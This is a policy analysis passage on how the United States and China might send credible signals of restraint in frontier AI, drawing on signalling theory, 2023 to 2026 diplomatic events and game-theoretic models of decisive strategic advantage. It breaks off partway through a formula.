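# Costly and Cheap Signals of AI Restraint Between Washington and Beijing

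## What holding back on frontier AI would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of training their successors. Companies in the United States and China lead the world in building these models. Leaders of both countries say the technology carries risks, and each government has reason to wonder whether the other would slow down if it expected the same in return. Holding back, or restraint, means choosing not to build, train, release or use frontier AI as fast or as far as one could. A country that trains smaller models because it cannot buy enough chips is not showing restraint, since it did not choose to hold back.

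### Frontier AI and compute

A single general-purpose model can write software, summarise contracts and look for security holes in programs. Its developer first trains it by running an enormous number of calculations over text and other data to adjust the billions of numbers that make up the model. The developer then runs the finished model to answer users, which is called inference. Both stages need compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Researchers measure compute in operations (the number of calculations in a training run) or in the electrical power a data centre draws.

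Compute matters in foreign policy because it is the most physical part of AI. Customs officers can stop a chip at a border, whereas outsiders struggle to tell how good a company's next model will be. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay hostile to American policy, traces how this idea grew into export controls. Washington began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In April 2025 it also banned the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits and which Chinese firms could use for inference. By May 2026 the dispute had moved to Nvidia's more advanced H200, whose sale to China was at an impasse according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The controls have not stopped Chinese firms from developing advanced models, including those that DeepSeek released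 in late 2024 and early 2025.

### Why each government suspects the other of racing

The suspicion arises because many people in Washington think that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) will win a decisive strategic advantage. AGI is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and a decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on rivals without serious risk. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that anyone can count on gaining such a lead. The holder would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory attack to a bearable level, and nobody knows whether AI would make that possible. But they add that a government may still act on the fear that a rival will gain this advantage, in the extreme case by starting a preventive war.

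Beijing has plenty of evidence that the United States is racing to win in AI. U.S. chip controls aim to slow Chinese companies. The White House describes its July 2025 AI Action Plan as more than 90 federal measures for winning the race, in a fact sheet relayed in Russian by 1news.az's *Белый дом*. President Trump has said that the main thing that matters in AI is beating China, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November 2026, he told a summit in Shenzhen chaired by Xi Jinping that the United States would not allow "anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

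Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, alleged in a White House memo that Chinese groups were running "industrial-scale" operations to take frontier AI from American firms. The telecoms and chip company Huawei is trying to rebuild the semiconductor supply chain inside China.

Nearly all of this could come from fear as well as ambition. A state that only wants to avoid falling behind would also guard its chips, fund domestic industry and boast of its lead. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety look like threats to another. The Cairo Review essay argues that believing the other side is ahead could matter more than who is actually ahead, and could even tempt one side to attack the other's data centres.

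### Four kinds of restraint

A country can hold back at several stages of a model's life, and holding back at one stage does not commit it to holding back at the others.

A developer can hold back as early as training, by not building a larger model it has the chips and money for, or by building it later or smaller. Governments could also agree on limits. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants talks between the two countries to aim at "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) disagree with him in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They think such talks would turn into arms control, for which the two sides lack the trust.

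A developer can also train a model and then not release it. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that the company would not release it to the public. Anthropic shared Mythos with selected partners through Project Glasswing so they could repair their systems first. The project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None of the organisations was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Withholding a model this way limits who can use it, but the developer keeps the model and whatever it learned by building it.

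Keeping AI out of certain military uses is another, separate form of restraint. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi each declared that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander note that the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of this announcement, because each already wanted the policy for its own reasons. A state can fully comply with the policy and still train the largest models in the world.

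Finally, a state that has a great advantage can decline to use it to threaten a rival's survival. Patell and Guest define restraint as a strategy in which the United States would decide not to pose an existential threat to its adversaries, even if it had AI that made such a threat easy to carry out. They call carrying it out "trampling". As an example of restraint, they suggest a public vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other states' sovereignty. As a precedent, they cite the Cold War, when the United States at some points shaped its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war against the Soviet Union. They argue that such reassurance serves the United States, and is not just a gift to its adversaries, because a preventive war would do the country great harm even if it won.

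Patell and Guest use "restraint" only for that last choice. They name two alternatives, keeping a balance of AI capabilities between states and not developing superintelligence at all, but treat both as outside their subject. Here the word mainly covers training and release, so their conclusions need some care when applied. A state could keep every promise they discuss while training as fast as its chips allow. And a state that never builds the dangerous model has no advantage to abuse, so it doesn't need to make a promise about its use.

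Restraint can also be conditional or unconditional. MacCarthy and Schonander favour what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls "parallel" action, in which each side holds back for its own reasons rather than because the other does. That may be easier to arrange, but it doesn't show whether either government would give up something it wanted in exchange for the same from its rival, which is what each would most like to know.

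### Who sends and who receives

In Washington the president speaks first, but several bodies can act independently of him. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Beijing summit of May 2026 that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on AI, and he pressed for an incident channel in the September talks before the next summit. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Bessent and Vice President JD Vance among its members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Commerce Department writes and enforces the chip rules. Congress can put a policy into law, which a later president cannot cancel alone, and some of its members want tough new limits on what American firms may sell to China.

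In Beijing, the Communist Party's leadership decides, and ministries and state media communicate its decisions. The Foreign Ministry confirmed the AI dialogue on 19 May 2026. Xinhua, the state news agency, published Xi's remark in Shenzhen that AI must always stay under human control, which Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* quotes. The choice of delegates also matters. When US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, the United States sent technical experts under a White House and a State Department official, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. The conversation drifted into trade and politics. MacCarthy and Schonander fear a repeat because they have heard a rumour that China may send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body.

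The companies that build frontier AI also send signals, even unintentionally. Patell and Guest give several reasons why a rival may read a firm's acts as the state's. The American government buys from these firms, and Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have all received defence awards with a ceiling of 200 million dollars. These ties may grow closer, and foreign officials may believe they are close even where they are loose. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who responded to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

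Events of 2026 have given Beijing more grounds for that view. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against dangerous queries. Three days later the government sent the company an export control order restricting foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public until the government relented. On 29 September technology executives signed an accord on AI on the same day as a presidential order about it (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Americans make a similar inference about China when they justify chip controls by "military-civil fusion", the idea that China's civilian firms serve its army. The Cairo Review essay rejects that idea and argues that the leading Chinese developers have little or no link to the military. Each capital can treat a company's decision as evidence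 about the other's government, even when that government had no part in it.

### "Super intelligence" in American documents

Since September 2026 the Trump administration has called AI "super intelligence", or SI. Trump proposed the change at the UN General Assembly on 22 September because he said "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order that tells federal agencies to use the new term in letters, reports, websites and policy documents. The order, printed in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives SI the federal statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations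 or decisions for goals that people have set, including a program that recommends films.

Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a theoretical stage at which machines surpass people in every intellectual domain, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains. The administration has in effect taken over an existing term, as Croxton (2026) remarks in *'Super Intelligence'*. So when Trump calls his country the world leader in superintelligence, he is claiming a lead in AI, and the "SI Dialogue" that he and Xi agreed on in September concerns AI in general. Documents from before the order use the old term, "AI", so a search of the American record needs both.

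The term's meaning may still change. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a definition for Congress to enact. Trump has since said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, will make the term mandatory, but The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reported that neither the commission nor the White House had details ready. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the White House also said China had agreed to the new term, but Xi used "artificial intelligence" in the remarks that Xinhua published in November.

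### The main moves since 2023

MacCarthy and Schonander are the source for Geneva, the nuclear statement, Anthropic's models and the Beijing summit. The Cairo Review covers the Chinese safety body and the H20 ban. 1news.az relays the White House's account of its own policies, and Business Today reported the news about OpenAI. The account of the Shenzhen meeting comes from The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. According to that article, the two presidents were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The UN votes, the company pledges and the remaining early entries are public record.

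| Date | Move |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden signs executive order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI |
| November 2023 | The US and China both sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a British summit |
| March 2024 | The UN General Assembly adopts an American AI resolution that China co-sponsors |
| May 2024 | American and Chinese officials discuss AI in Geneva |
| May 2024 | Sixteen AI companies, one of them Chinese, make safety pledges in Seoul |
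| July 2024 | The General Assembly adopts a Chinese AI resolution that the US co-sponsors |
| July 2024 | The Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee calls for an AI safety oversight system |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | Chinese AI firms sign safety commitments through an industry association |
| January 2025 | Trump returns to office and revokes Biden's AI measures |
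| February 2025 | China presents its own AI safety body in Paris |
| April 2025 | The US bans exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China |
| June 2025 | The US renames its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan |
| March 2026 | The White House publishes a national framework with proposals for AI legislation |
| April 2026 | Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos from the public |
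| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing on a government dialogue about AI |
| June 2026 | The US restricts foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Washington on an "SI Dialogue" and an incident channel |
| September 2026 | Trump orders agencies to say "super intelligence"; technology executives sign an accord |
| September 2026 | OpenAI cancels the launch of a new model over safety concerns |
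| October 2026 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

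## What makes a signal hard to fake

A government that wants to hold back on frontier AI has good reason to tell its rival so, but a government that plans to race can say the same thing. Game theorists call a sender's private preferences its type. Here the two types are a restrainer, which would hold back if its rival did, and a racer, which would not. Cheap talk is a statement that a racer would lose as little by making as a restrainer would. Xi Jinping's remark in Shenzhen that AI must always stay under human control is an example, because a Chinese leadership that planned to race would have lost little by publishing it.

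### Costs that differ between types

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence published the classic account of how to get past cheap talk, using hiring as his example. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be, and every applicant claims to be productive. Spence supposed that productive people find it easier to earn a degree. If the degree takes enough work, the higher wage that comes with it is worth the effort only for them. An employer can then trust the degree as evidence of productivity, even if the applicant learned nothing useful while earning it. If everyone found the degree equally hard, employers could learn nothing from it, no matter how many years it took.

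A costly signal of restraint is a statement or act that a racer would lose more by copying than it would gain. A signal separates the two types if only restrainers send it, and pools them if both do. A restrainer may also lose something by sending the signal, but not so much that it is unwilling to send it. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a credible signal has to be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender, but an honest one may lose nothing by sending it. High spending therefore proves little by itself. A government that spends a billion dollars on AI safety research has not shown restraint if a racer would spend the same money to make its own models more reliable.

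Observers can also learn from behaviour that nobody staged for them. The political scientist Robert Jervis called such behaviour an index in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A diplomatic note has its meaning by convention, so a dishonest government can send one as easily as an honest government can. An index is harder to fake because it depends on what the sender wants or can do. For example, a company signs a ten-year contract for a power station's output because it needs the electricity, and foreign analysts can infer from the contract how much AI it plans to train and run. An index loses value once the sender knows who is watching and has the means to change the behaviour for show.

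### Four ways to pay for a signal

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways a leader can make a signal costly. The leader can sink costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops, or tie hands by creating a cost that applies only if he or she breaks the commitment. Fearon's main example of tying hands is audience costs, the political punishment a leader suffers at home for not following through.

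In Fearon's game-theoretic model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not apply in every real case.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that Fearon's two kinds of cost differ both in when the sender incurs them and in whether they depend on the sender keeping its word. These two differences allow four combinations, and researchers had studied only two of them.

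| | Price is the same whatever the sender does later | Price depends on whether the sender keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| Sender pays now | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| Sender pays later | Installment cost | Tied hands |

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the four mechanisms to AI. Its examples show how the mechanisms might work, though a racer could easily copy several of them.

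**Tied hands** are commitments that carry a penalty only if the sender breaks them. CSET's examples are AI policy statements by a single government, votes in multilateral bodies, and public commitments to test AI models. Such a commitment is cheap talk if no voters, allies or courts would punish the government for breaking it.

**Sunk costs** are costs that a sender pays immediately, whatever it does later. CSET's examples include licensing requirements for AI algorithms and large investments in facilities for testing AI. But a sender that plans to race ahead in AI also needs to know whether its models work, so it might build a test facility anyway.

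**Installment costs** are future costs that the sender will bear whatever it does. CSET suggests long-running checks on AI systems, and tools that account for how data centres use their chips. A government that made its data centres install such tools would pay to run them every year and would also give up some secrecy. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. A rival has reason to doubt installments that are easy to stop paying, and Quek argues that the sender may then also need to tie its hands, for example by passing a law that requires the payments.

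**Reducible costs** are costs that a sender bears upfront but recovers by keeping its word. Quek compares them to packing your bags before threatening to move out, since someone who does leave has already done the packing. CSET's main AI example is investment in interpretable models, whose inner workings people can inspect. A developer recovers much of this investment if it then slows down to inspect its models, and less if it races on. Even then it recovers something, because engineers can use the same tools to find faults and improve performance.

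CSET describes costly signals in general as those whose sender loses something if it backs down. This fits tied-hands signals well, but a sunk cost hurts the sender whether or not it backs down.

Most real signals combine several mechanisms. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy publicly staked his reputation on a naval blockade. He warned that it could last for months, which created installment costs. He also evacuated the families of American personnel from Guantanamo, which Quek counts as a reducible cost because it would have reduced American losses in a war. Shortly before the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote a letter proposing a settlement, he received a report that American hospitals were preparing for casualties. It was one of several warnings he received that day, so nobody can say how much it influenced him.

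### What Quek's experiments found

Quek tested how people react to each mechanism. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. They all read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person to one mechanism and a cost level of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly".

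People in the sunk-cost group read that X had paid this price and could not recover it. In the reducible-cost group, X had paid the price and would get all of it back by fulfilling its threat, but none of it otherwise. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). These were the average ratings:

| Mechanism | Price 0 | Price 2 | Price 10 |
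|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk costs and tied hands, a high price made the threat more believable than a price of zero, but a low price did not. For installment costs, even the difference between prices of 0 and 10 was small enough to be due to chance. Quek takes this as a sign that people discount future payments. Only reducible costs made a threat more believable at the low price as well as the high one.

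The low price scored slightly worse than no price in three of the four groups. These differences could also be due to chance, but Quek sees the general pattern as support for Fearon's idea that a sender who pays only a little may reveal that it was unwilling to pay more.

It is safer to compare scores along the table's rows than down its columns. The costless threats should all be equally believable, yet their scores ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on how Quek worded them, a bigger gap than the one between a costless threat and a costly one in the sunk-cost group.

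The experiments also differ from the situation between Washington and Beijing. Participants judged imaginary countries with no history, whereas officials judge a rival they have watched for decades. Quek cites a study in which an elite sample responded to costly signals much as the public did, which reduces this worry somewhat. In a separate set of signalling-game experiments from 2016, Quek found that players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, but the players who received the signal gave way equally often with or without it. So a costly signal can be real evidence of resolve and still fail to persuade the other side. The most important difference is that Quek tested threats to fight, while a government that wants to show restraint has to make a believable promise not to do something.

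### Why reassurance costs even an honest sender

Promises of restraint are harder to make believable than threats. Yoder calls them reassurance, meaning an attempt to convince another state that one's goals are compatible with its own. A state that wants to look determined can buy weapons, and if it really is determined, it recovers some of their price because they also help it in a war. A state that wants to look peaceful can give weapons up, but this leaves it more exposed to its rival and to third countries even if it is sincere. Honest states may therefore refuse to send strong signals of reassurance, so dishonest states only have to copy weak ones.

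Mikhail Gorbachev's arms cuts show what an honest sender can lose. On 8 December 1987 he and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Brookings (2016) puts the total at 2,692 missiles by the end of the three-year elimination period. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. To reach the treaty, the Soviet Union gave up some of its military's most advanced systems, especially the Oka missile, according to Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that his country would also cut 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks, without making this conditional on Western cuts.

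Gorbachev's arms cuts were evidence of peaceful intentions because a Soviet leader who planned to invade Western Europe would have needed the tanks, and so would have lost more by giving them up. But the Soviet economy was in trouble, and even a hostile leader might have wanted to spend less on the army for a few years. Gorbachev had also released dissidents from internal exile and loosened emigration rules, which Western governments could read as an index of how he saw the world. So it is hard to tell how much the arms cuts alone achieved. About a week after the 1988 speech, President-elect George H. W. Bush said that talks on strategic arms would have to wait. *The End of the Cold War*, a chapter on Soviet-American relations from 1985 to 1990, asks whether the two sides came to trust each other's intentions or stayed uncertain about them, and scholars still disagree.

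In principle, a leader could avoid these losses by tying hands instead, because a sender is penalized only if it breaks its word. Yoder doubts that this works well for reassurance. Voters often dislike concessions to a rival, so they are unlikely to punish a leader who breaks a promise to make one. Experiments have found that audience costs are weaker for assurances than for threats, or absent. An American president who promised Beijing a slowdown and then abandoned it might even gain support at home.

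Reiter (2025) argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that states avoid tying their hands at all because they want to stay free to keep out of the wrong war. His evidence comes mainly from Cold War threats. The same motive probably applies to AI, since a government that promised not to train larger models would want a way out if it suspected its rival of cheating.

Yoder adds that reassurance becomes harder when one country is growing stronger. In the early 2000s, China largely cooperated with US-led institutions. Some American observers noted that a China with hostile aims would have done the same, because cooperation helped it avoid containment while it grew. Similarly, a country that is behind in compute has a reason to call for limits on AI whether it is a restrainer or a racer. The same call from the leading country is stronger evidence of restraint because that country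 has more to lose.

The receiver may also not know which issue motivates an act. Yoder's example is China's push for control of the South China Sea, which could be about natural resources, military power, trade routes or national identity. The United States would care much more about some of these motives than others. If Beijing delays a chatbot's release to censor its answers, an American analyst could mistake the delay for caution about frontier AI.

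Andrew Kydd modelled reassurance as a two-round game in a 2000 article and in his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Each state can make a limited concession in the first round, then faces a bigger choice between cooperation and conflict in the second. A trustworthy state prefers to cooperate if the other does, while an untrustworthy one prefers to cheat. Kydd found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for cooperation. The first concession has to be large enough that an untrustworthy state won't make it just to cheat later, but small enough that a trustworthy state will risk it.

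Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a long dispute about whether such a concession is usually available. Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about each other, doubt it. Others think peaceful states should always be able to find one. Yoder (2026) takes a middle view, that reassurance is possible under some conditions but harder than most earlier models imply.

### How long a pause would have to last

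An example with invented numbers shows how a signal can be too small or too large. Suppose the United States could pause the training of its largest models to show China that it is a restrainer, and China would slow down too if the pause convinced it. Each month of delay sets a restrainer back 2/3 of a point and a racer 2 points, because a racer cares more about its lead. Convincing China is worth 5 points to a restrainer and 8 to a racer, which could use China's slowdown to pull further ahead.

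| Length of pause | Cost to a restrainer | Cost to a racer | Who would pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | 6 | Both |
| 6 months | 4 | 12 | Only the restrainer |
| 9 months | 6 | 18 | Neither |

A racer would copy a three-month pause, losing 6 points to gain 8, but not a six-month pause, which would lose it 12 points for the same gain. The racer breaks even at four months (8 divided by 2) and the restrainer at seven and a half (5 divided by 2/3). So only pauses between 4 and 7.5 months separate the two types. China should learn nothing from a shorter pause, and neither type of American government would choose a longer one.

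These numbers also illustrate Yoder's point about honest senders. If pausing left a restrainer more exposed to its rivals and so raised its monthly cost from 2/3 to 1.25, the restrainer would also give up at four months, and no length of pause would separate the types.

China also has to estimate correctly how much a racer loses by delaying. If Chinese analysts thought that an American racer lost only 1 point per month of delay, they would expect a racer to accept a delay of almost eight months. They would then dismiss a six-month pause by a genuine restrainer, and the restrainer would not be willing to pause long enough to convince them.

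### How much a signal should change a rival's mind

Real signals rarely separate restrainers from racers perfectly, so a receiver has to weigh each act by its likelihood ratio, the probability that a restrainer would do it divided by the probability that a racer would. An act with a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, the receiver multiplies its earlier odds that the other side is a restrainer by this ratio.

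Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Chinese analysts think there is a 20% chance that the United States is a restrainer, or odds of 1 to 4. If the United States signs a declaration on AI safety that 95% of restrainers and 90% of racers would sign, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, and the analysts should raise their estimate to about 21%. If it instead does something that 60% of restrainers and 6% of racers would do, the ratio is 10, and the odds rise to 2.5 to 1, or a chance of about 71%.

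The absence of a signal can also be evidence. If the United States could have sent the second signal and did not, the analysts should lower their estimate from 20% to about 10%. Ten weak signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, would together raise the estimate from 20% to about 31%, but only if each were independent evidence. A country that is racing and signs one harmless declaration will probably sign the next, so later declarations add little evidence.

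Nobody can measure these probabilities for real governments, but three questions help to estimate them:

- **What would a racer have lost by doing it?** This matters most for the ratio, because racers avoid what is expensive for them.
- **Can the sender undo it?** If a government can end a pause whenever it likes, a racer can start one and drop it as soon as the rival has slowed down.
- **Could the rival see it?** A company that quietly decides not to train a model has held back, but a foreign government that never hears of it has no reason to change its view.

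Even a signal that does well on all three counts can be misread. Analysts might mistake an ordinary delay, such as one caused by a chip shortage, for a deliberate pause. Suppose the act with the ratio of 10 was a training pause, and analysts make this mistake in one out of five cases where there was no pause. They would then report a pause by 68% of restrainers and about 25% of racers. The ratio falls from 10 to about 2.7, and a reported pause raises their estimate that the other side is a restrainer to only 41%, rather than 71%. More openness would reduce these mistakes, but CSET warns that openness conflicts with privacy and security, since a developer that reveals its training plans also reveals some of its secrets.

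CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that not all signals are intentional, and that companies may think about the costs of signaling differently from governments or from firms in other countries. If a company holds back a model because of a lawsuit or a shortage of chips, officials abroad may still look for a message from its government. CSET also warns that a signal can cost more than its sender intended. When the United States promotes AI that respects human rights and privacy, it risks a rift with partners who don't share those values and accusations of hypocrisy when it falls short of them.

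Finally, receivers tend to see what they expect. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* argues that distrust can lead policymakers to dismiss cooperative signals and misread an opponent's motives. An American official who is sure that China is racing may explain any Chinese delay as a shortage of chips. He would then put the likelihood ratio near 1 and keep his opinion, even if China delayed on purpose and gave up a lot to do so. The same work suggests that states can overcome distrust through unilateral concessions or a series of small agreements that let each side test the other at limited risk. Small agreements limit what a government loses if its rival is lying, but a racer can also keep them without giving up much, as it could with the three-month pause.

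## Why a large enough prize defeats most signals

The six-month pause in the earlier example separated the two types only because a racer stood to gain no more than 8 points by fooling China. Suppose it stood to gain 20, because a Chinese slowdown would give it time to build AI that China could never match. A racer still loses 2 points per month of delay, so it would now copy any pause shorter than 10 months. A restrainer still won't pause for longer than 7.5 months. A racer would therefore copy every pause that a restrainer is willing to make, and China would learn nothing from a pause.

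| Racer's gain from convincing China | Racer copies pauses shorter than | Restrainer pauses for up to | Pauses that separate the types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 months | 7.5 months | 4 to 7.5 months |
| 12 | 6 months | 7.5 months | 6 to 7.5 months |
| 15 | 7.5 months | 7.5 months | None |
| 20 | 10 months | 7.5 months | None |

A pause no longer distinguishes a racer from a restrainer once the racer's gain reaches 15 points, three times the restrainer's 5, because the racer also loses three times as much from each month of delay. A pause can distinguish them only if the ratio of the racer's losses to the restrainer's is greater than the ratio of their gains.

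The gap in gains from frontier AI could be very wide, because some people expect the winner to get a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest analyzed how a prize of that size affects each of the four types of costly signal.

### A game with a decisive lead

Patell and Guest turned Fearon's 1997 game about threats into a game about promises. State A, which stands for the United States, is on its way to a decisive advantage. State B is a rival that fears what A will do with it. A is either restrained or aggressive, and B knows only the odds. The game has three steps:

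1. A chooses the size of its signal, m.
2. B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. A war ends the game and costs each side c.
3. If B did not attack, A obtains its advantage and decides whether to use it against B.

If A uses its lead, B loses V_B, which is more than the war would have cost it. An aggressive A gains V_D and a restrained A gains nothing. If A leaves the lead unused, both sides get zero, apart from any price A has paid for its signal. The four mechanisms differ only in when A has to pay m. For an aggressive A, the payoffs are:

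| Mechanism | B starts a war | A uses its lead | A leaves its lead unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | −c | V_D − m | 0 |
| Reducible cost | −c − m | V_D − m | 0 |
| Sunk cost | −c − m | V_D − m | −m |
| Installment cost | −c | V_D − m | −m |

To illustrate the table with invented numbers, suppose the war lowers each side's payoff by 10, B loses 40 if A uses its lead, and an aggressive A gains 30 from dominance.

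With tied hands or reducible costs, an aggressive A compares V_D − m with zero, so a penalty of 30 or more makes it leave the lead unused. Both types of A will then keep the promise, so B can refrain from war without learning which type it faces. This route to safety differs from Spence's separating signals because the penalty changes what A wants to do instead of revealing A's type.

The same penalty cannot separate the types, however large it is. Suppose only a restrained A sent the signal, and B attacked whenever it saw none. An aggressive A that stayed silent would be attacked and lose 10. It would therefore copy the signal, which gives it at least zero because the penalty applies only if it breaks its word.

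Patell and Guest find one exception. An aggressive government may fear leaving its lead unused, for instance because B might then build powerful AI of its own and erase the lead. If r is the strength of that fear, the types separate when r is at least c and m is at least V_D + c, which here means a fear of at least 10 and a penalty of at least 40. An aggressive A would then rather fight at once than make a promise and either break it or keep it. B does learn A's type in this case, but it responds to an aggressive A by attacking.

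Sunk and installment costs fail more completely. A pays m whether or not it uses its lead, so the payment doesn't affect that decision, and an aggressive A uses its lead no matter how much it has spent. The spending also doesn't reveal A's type, because a restrained A would spend up to 10 to avoid a war, while an aggressive A would spend up to 40 to avoid the same war and win a prize of 30. Adding the fear r does not change this. B's estimate of A's type therefore stays the same, and under these payoffs B holds back only if it already put the chance of an aggressive A at 25% or less.

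This last result assumes that a given signal costs both types the same, unlike the degree in Spence's hiring example. If the signal cost an aggressive A at least four times as much as a restrained one, a restrained A could send a signal that cost it 10, copying it would cost an aggressive A at least 40, and sunk costs would separate the types. A training pause might meet that condition.

### Penalties that shrink as the sender grows

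In the model, a promise holds if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the prize. But A would face the penalty after it had become far more powerful than anyone who might impose it, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. Governments usually punish each other for broken promises through later dealings, such as trade or alliances, and a state with a decisive advantage could do without many of those. A deposit would also deter less, because one worth 3% of the American economy today would be worth 0.3% if AI made that economy ten times larger.

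Yoder's doubts about whether voters would punish a broken assurance apply here too, although the experimental evidence is mixed. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. They also expect even a dominant state to face some reputational cost, because ruling as a tyrant is worse than outgrowing everyone else, but they doubt that this is enough by itself. Reducible costs, such as assets that a third party holds and returns only if A behaves, do not rely on voters, though they still have to match the prize.

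Beijing must also guess how large Washington thinks the prize is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's proclamation "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese analyst who takes him at his word would set V_D very high and regard almost any penalty as too small.

### How much doubt about the future a rival can bear

A signal may be sincere when a government sends it but worthless a few years later, because new leaders take office and the same leaders may want more once dominance becomes possible. Patell and Guest call this the type-shift problem. They add that rivals may assume the worst, because no official has ever held that much power, so none has a record of using it well.

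Suppose B is convinced that A is restrained today but sees a probability p that A will turn aggressive before A gets its lead. If B waits, it expects to lose p × V_B. If it attacks, it loses c. B will therefore wait only if p ≤ c/V_B. With c = 10 and V_B = 40, B will accept at most a 25% chance that A turns aggressive. At 20%, B expects to lose 8 by waiting, less than the 10 it would lose in a war. At 30%, it expects to lose 12.

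If the chance of change is 7% a year, the cumulative chance reaches the one-quarter limit in four years, the length of one presidential term. Washington reversed much of its AI policy after the change of president in January 2025, so Beijing has little reason to assume the yearly chance is near zero. The limit is lower if B doubts that A is restrained now. If B is only 90% sure, it can accept at most about a 17% chance of a later change.

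The condition assumes that a newly aggressive A would break its promise. But A would still face the penalty m, and would keep the promise if m is at least as large as V_D. A change of type is therefore dangerous only if the penalty is too small, or if the new leaders see a bigger prize than their predecessors did or care less about the penalty. Patell and Guest acknowledge that one could model the shift in other ways. In the meantime, they suggest steady diplomacy, since each round of talks gives the rival new evidence about who is in charge and what they want.

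### The dispute over decisive advantage

If B could still strike back after A obtained its lead, V_D would shrink and might even turn negative, and A would then leave its lead unused without any penalty at all. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a formula that shows how fast this happens in a nuclear standoff. A first strike pays only if the prize exceeds

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

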